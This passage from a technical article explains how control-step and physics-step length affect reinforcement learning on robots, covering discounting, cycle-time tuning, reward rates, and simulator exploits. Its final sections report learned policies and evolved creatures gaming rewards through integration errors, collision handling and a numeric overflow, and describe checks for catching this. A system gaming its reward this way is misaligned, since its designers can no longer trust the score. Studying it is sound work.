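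On real hardware, steps also vary in length. An algorithm can handle this by raising the discount factor to the power of the elapsed time. But De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual formula gives the first reward full weight, even though that reward arrives only at the end of the first step. This is harmless if all steps are equally long, because it multiplies every return by the same number. If step lengths vary, an action gets full credit even when its reward arrives after a long delay.

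De Asis and Sutton discount the first reward too. With the γ of 0.25 per second used in their experiment, that reward gets a weight of 0.95 after a normal step of 40 milliseconds and 0.25 after a communication failure of one second. They tested this on a simulated motor whose time steps varied randomly in length. When both versions were properly tuned, the corrected one never did worse than the uncorrected one, and its advantage grew as the average step got longer. Lupu and colleagues use the correction in one of their two learning algorithms.

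### Why very short actions look alike

Even with the right discount, some algorithms fail when steps become very short. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s for one step and following the policy after that. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. Tallec and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions,

Q(s, a) = v(s) + (a term proportional to δt),

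where v(s) is the value of the state itself. As δt shrinks, the values of all actions converge on v(s), and the estimates no longer show which action is best.

Suppose a state is worth 10 points and a certain wrong action loses 1 point per second compared with the right one. At 10 Hz, a tenth of a second passes before the robot can correct the mistake, so the two actions are worth 10 and 9.9. At 1,000 Hz, they are worth 10 and 9.999. A network whose estimates are off by 0.02 would usually rank the actions correctly at 10 Hz, but at 1,000 Hz its ranking would be close to random.

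Tallec and colleagues' solution is to learn v(s) separately from the difference between actions, and to divide that difference by δt:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − v(s)) / δt.

In the example, A is −1 for the wrong action at either frequency. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, must also shrink in proportion to δt. Otherwise, the network changes more per second just because it receives more updates.

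Exploration also needs to change. Agents often explore by occasionally taking a random action, but hundreds of tiny random pushes per second in all directions largely cancel out, so a robot arm barely departs from its usual path. Tallec and colleagues instead add a random disturbance that drifts slowly, so it pushes in one direction long enough to have an effect.

They compared the new method with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. As steps got shorter, DDPG did worse on two tasks and became less reliable on a third. A shorter horizon can't explain this, because they had already converted DDPG's discount to match the step length. The new method performed reasonably at all step lengths on three tasks. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, its performance still depended on step length, and the results on the fifth task were too noisy to interpret.

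### Cycle times on a real arm

Engineers also call the length of a control step the cycle time. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, tested its effect on a UR5 industrial robot arm that learned to reach for random targets in four-second episodes. The arm performed better with a cycle time of 80 milliseconds than with the standard 40, and worse with 8 or 160.

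Long control cycles reduce precision and produce fewer decisions per minute to learn from. With short cycles, the arm hardly moves between observations, so it is difficult to learn what an action did. A policy with short cycles also has to learn to repeat similar commands so that the arm picks up speed, which long cycles do automatically.

The discount factor may explain part of the loss at the 8-millisecond cycle time. Mahmood and colleagues used 0.995 per step at every cycle time, which gives an effective horizon of 200 steps. Those steps last 8 seconds at the standard cycle time but only 1.6 seconds at 8 milliseconds, less than half an episode.

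Delays harmed learning more than the choice of cycle time did. When the researchers delayed the commands to the motors by a random amount averaging just 2 milliseconds, the arm failed to learn. A newer system, *Chronos Policy* (2026), gives the policy the capture time of each observation and the intended start time of each action. This made robots more robust to timing errors in simulation and on hardware.

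In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) looked for settings that an engineer could convert from one cycle time to another. They began with a simulated arm and PPO, the algorithm GRPO is derived from. With its usual settings, PPO failed to learn at a cycle time of 4 milliseconds.

The batch size was part of the problem. PPO collects a fixed number of steps before each round of updates, so a batch of 2,000 steps covers 32 seconds of experience at 16 milliseconds per step but only 8 seconds at 4 milliseconds. Farrahi and Mahmood therefore made the batch size inversely proportional to the step length.

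This also worked on a real UR5 robot arm. With settings chosen for 40-millisecond control steps, PPO did much worse at 10 milliseconds. After the researchers increased the batch from 400 steps to 1,600 and made a similar change to the mini-batch size, the arm learned to perform as well as at 40 milliseconds or slightly better.

Converting the discount gave mixed results. The table shows how another algorithm, SAC, did on the real arm. The look-ahead times follow from the rule of thumb.

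| Cycle time | Discount per step | Looks ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 0.9227 (tuned) | 0.5 s | Best |
| 120 ms | 0.99 (usual setting) | 12 s | Much worse |
| 120 ms | 0.9227 (tuned at 40 ms) | 1.6 s | Somewhat better |
| 120 ms | 0.786 (tuned, then converted) | 0.6 s | Almost as good as the best |

The conversion worked well here because it started from a good horizon. Farrahi and Mahmood also converted SAC's usual discount of 0.99 on a simulated task, and this made performance worse at short cycle times. The best discount at 16 milliseconds was about 0.85, which gives a horizon of only 0.1 seconds, while 0.99 gives 1.6 seconds, so the conversion preserved a horizon that was far too long. Leaving the discount at 0.99 for a 4-millisecond cycle shortened the horizon to 0.4 seconds, which happened to be closer to the best value.

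For PPO, the conversion also hurt performance at short cycle times. Farrahi and Mahmood suspect that the update becomes noisier as more decisions contribute to it, and they convert PPO's discount only when the cycle is longer than the original. An engineer still has to tune the settings once for each task, but not for each cycle time.

### Reward per decision and reward per second

A policy can also choose how long each action lasts. A standing robot could then hold one command for a while and make rapid corrections only when someone pushes it. But the policy then controls the number of seconds per decision, so it matters whether the reward counts seconds or decisions.

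A semi-Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model for such tasks. After each action, the agent receives a new state, a reward r and a duration τ, and both r and τ may be random. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, explain that the natural goal for a task with no fixed end is the highest reward per unit of time. If a policy repeats the same kind of action, its long-run rate is

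ρ = (expected reward) / (expected duration).

Suppose a robot can pick up objects with a quick grasp, which earns 1.0 point in 2 seconds, or a careful grasp, which earns 1.5 points in 5 seconds. The careful grasp earns more per decision, but the quick one earns more per second: 0.5 points compared with 0.3. An algorithm that ignores durations would learn the careful grasp and earn 1,080 points an hour instead of 1,800.

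Dividing each reward by its own duration and averaging the results doesn't give the long-run rate either. Suppose every object is worth 1 point. A steady routine always takes 2.5 seconds per object, so it earns 0.4 points per second. A hasty routine takes 1 second half of the time and 9 seconds the other half, when it drops the object and has to search for it. It earns 2 points every 10 seconds on average, or 0.2 points per second. But its per-object rates are 1 and 0.11, which average 0.56. A reward based on this average would favour the hasty routine, even though it moves half as many objects in the same time. The policy could increase this reward by making its durations more uneven.

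Lupu and colleagues do average the ratios when they report their robot's speed, which is harmless because all their steps have the same length.

Shtossel and colleagues propose a version of the harmonic mean, which gives the correct average for speeds over equal distances. A car that covers the same distance at 20 and then 40 km/h averages 26.7 km/h, not the arithmetic mean of 30. But the harmonic mean can be wrong when rewards differ. A robot that alternates the quick and careful grasps earns 2.5 points every 7 seconds, or 0.357 per second. The harmonic mean of the two grasps' rates, 0.5 and 0.3 points per second, is 0.375.

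### Charging for time

Several algorithms pursue the long-run rate by charging each action for the time it takes. They replace the reward r with

r − ρ·τ,

where ρ is an estimate of what the agent could earn per second. The estimate can start at zero and improve as training goes on:

- At a charge of 0, the careful grasp scores 1.5 and the quick one 1.0, so the agent chooses the careful grasp and earns 0.3 per second.
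- At a charge of 0.3 per second, the careful grasp scores 0 and the quick one 0.4, so the agent switches and earns 0.5 per second.
- At a charge of 0.5 per second, the quick grasp scores 0 and the careful one −1, so the agent keeps the quick grasp and the estimate stops changing.

A designer who guessed a fixed time penalty could easily get it wrong, because the careful grasp still scores higher at any penalty below 0.17 points per second.

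*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, this procedure finds the best rate in a finite number of rounds if each estimate is exact. The paper applies the procedure to software agents rather than robots. The agents write programs that train machine-learning models, and some programs can take much longer to run than others. With the same time budget, agents trained with the charge scored 19% higher on average on a set of machine-learning tasks than agents trained without it. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) proves that a form of Q-learning also converges on a solution for the long-run rate with finitely many states and actions.

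Discounting by the second is another way to account for time. *SOAR* (2026), a system that assigns orders and schedules robots in warehouses, makes decisions at irregular intervals and raises its discount to the power of the time between them. With a discount of 0.9 per second, repeating the quick grasp forever is worth 4.3 points and repeating the careful one is worth 2.2. With a discount of 0.9 per decision, the careful grasp is again worth more, at 13.5 points compared with 9 for the quick one.

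### Charging for decisions

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, let a robot's policy choose both an action and the number of control steps for which to hold it. They charge for each decision, because running the policy takes computing power and frequent changes of command can wear out the motors. An action held for n steps earns

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ − c,

where c is the cost of a decision.

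The task reward accumulates at every control step, so the policy can't increase it just by deciding more often. The same is true of an Atari agent that chooses its own frame repeats. But if each decision earned a fixed bonus, a policy that chose 0.05-second actions would collect the bonus ten times as often as one that chose 0.5-second actions.

An engineer can limit how often the policy makes a decision, for example to at most 60% of control steps, instead of setting c by hand. During training, the program raises c when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy stays below. In simulation, the task reward with limits of 60% and above was about as high as when the policy decided at every step, but limits of 30 to 40% reduced it.

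On a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, the policy made about 365 decisions per 1,000 control steps and earned slightly more task reward than a policy that decided at every step. It made about 17 decisions per second while the robot stood still, and the rate rose to 50 when someone pushed the robot. On a small remote-controlled car, the method performed about as well as deciding at every step, with 21% less total throttle movement.

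Sukhija and colleagues also trained a Go1 policy at a fixed 20 Hz in simulation, close to the adaptive policy's average rate. The average rewards were similar, but across five training runs the fixed policy's results ranged from 21.5 to 31.7, while the adaptive policy's ranged from 29.7 to 30.6. In this test, letting the policy choose when to make each decision made training more reliable but didn't clearly raise the average reward.

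### Free energy from a simulator

Most robot policies learn at least partly in simulation, which adds another time unit. A physics simulator calculates motion in its own steps, which are usually shorter than the control steps. In their simulated arm task, Farrahi and Mahmood kept the physics step at 2 milliseconds and changed only how many physics steps each action lasted. If they had changed the physics step too, the same actions could have produced different movements.

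The simplest way to calculate motion is the Euler method. At each step, the simulator assumes that speed and force stay constant for h seconds, moves each object accordingly and then recalculates the forces. This creates an error whenever the force changes during the step. For a weight on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (2πf·h)²,

where f is the number of swings per second. A real spring of this kind would keep the same energy forever. With h = 0.01 seconds, a weight that swings once per second gains about 48% in energy every second. At five swings per second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold in the same time. Shortening the step to 0.001 seconds reduces these gains to 4% and a factor of 2.7. The fastest movements therefore gain the most energy, and a policy that earns reward for distance could learn to shake.

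*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that could swim. Some evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors from the simulator's Euler method drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

A policy can also exploit the way a simulator handles collisions. The simulator may check for contact only once per step. If a step lasts 0.01 seconds, a foot moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres between checks, so it can be well below the floor before the simulator detects the contact. The simulator then pushes the foot out, which can give it more energy than it had before the collision.

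Nick Cheney and co-workers used an evolutionary search to design simulated soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer physics steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots that exploited this by having only a few cells. Their steps were so long that their undersides sank into the ground, and the simulator repeatedly pushed them back up, which made them vibrate across the floor.

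The score depended on distance covered. A design could change the number of simulated seconds per physics step by changing its size, which made the gap between the two units exploitable. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its step length.

Some simulator exploits do not involve the step length. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a program had to brake a landing aircraft gently. It applied a force so large that the value overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero, which gave it a perfect score. Shorter steps would not have fixed this error. The accounts show that such exploits occur but not how often, because the editors chose them for being surprising.

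### What happens on real hardware

Lupu and colleagues found a similar exploit with reinforcement learning and could test it on a physical robot. In their early experiments, policies earned a high reward by jittering the simulated robot's feet to move it forward, but the physical robot could not reproduce the movement.

To repair the simulator, they sent rapid commands to the motors and watched whether the robot slid along the ground. They adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contact until the robot stopped sliding, and made the simulated motors respond more slowly. These repairs left the length of the physics step unchanged, so the step length may not have caused the exploit.

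In a later test, ten policies that walked at 13 to 23 centimetres per second in simulation each ran on the physical robot for ten minutes. All walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot. A simulator can therefore be good enough for training policies to walk but still be a poor guide to which one will walk best on the real robot.

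Training directly on the robot avoids simulator exploits. The physical robot learned to walk in about an hour, reaching 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the simpler of two algorithms. But hardware training is slow and wears out parts. Each of the 2,304 simulated policies had the equivalent of about 13 hours of practice.

### Finding and preventing simulator exploits

Assembly tasks are especially vulnerable because success depends on a tight fit. *Midas* (2022) describes policies trained in Bullet, a widely used simulator, to insert a peg into a hole. In many of the successful attempts, the peg overlapped the walls of the hole. The developers built a simulator in which solid parts can't overlap, and policies trained in it completed the task without overlap.

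*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a contact method that guarantees objects won't overlap doesn't determine how stiff or slippery a particular object is. Engineers still have to measure those properties to make a simulation realistic.

*IndustReal* (2023) keeps an imperfect simulator but changes how much the policy learns from each episode. If two parts overlap by more than 1 millimetre at any point in an episode, the training program ignores that episode's reward. One version also gives less weight to episodes with overlaps below that limit, and it was the best at both avoiding overlap and learning the task. The method works only for faults that the simulator can measure, and it would not have caught a robot that slid forward by jittering its feet.

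A more general check is to change the physics step and see whether the behaviour still works. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful attempts with shorter steps, tighter error limits or slightly different contact settings, and discarding behaviours that no longer succeed. Sims's twitching swimmers would probably have failed this test, because the energy they gained depended on the step length. The check takes little compute because it uses shorter steps only for the sample, not throughout training.

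Simulators can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that, in simulated benchmarks, a robot often places an object correctly and the contact calculation then throws it out of position. The benchmark checks only where the object ends up, so it records a failure. The paper identifies these cases by replaying the episode exactly, then running it again with one setting of the contact calculation changed.
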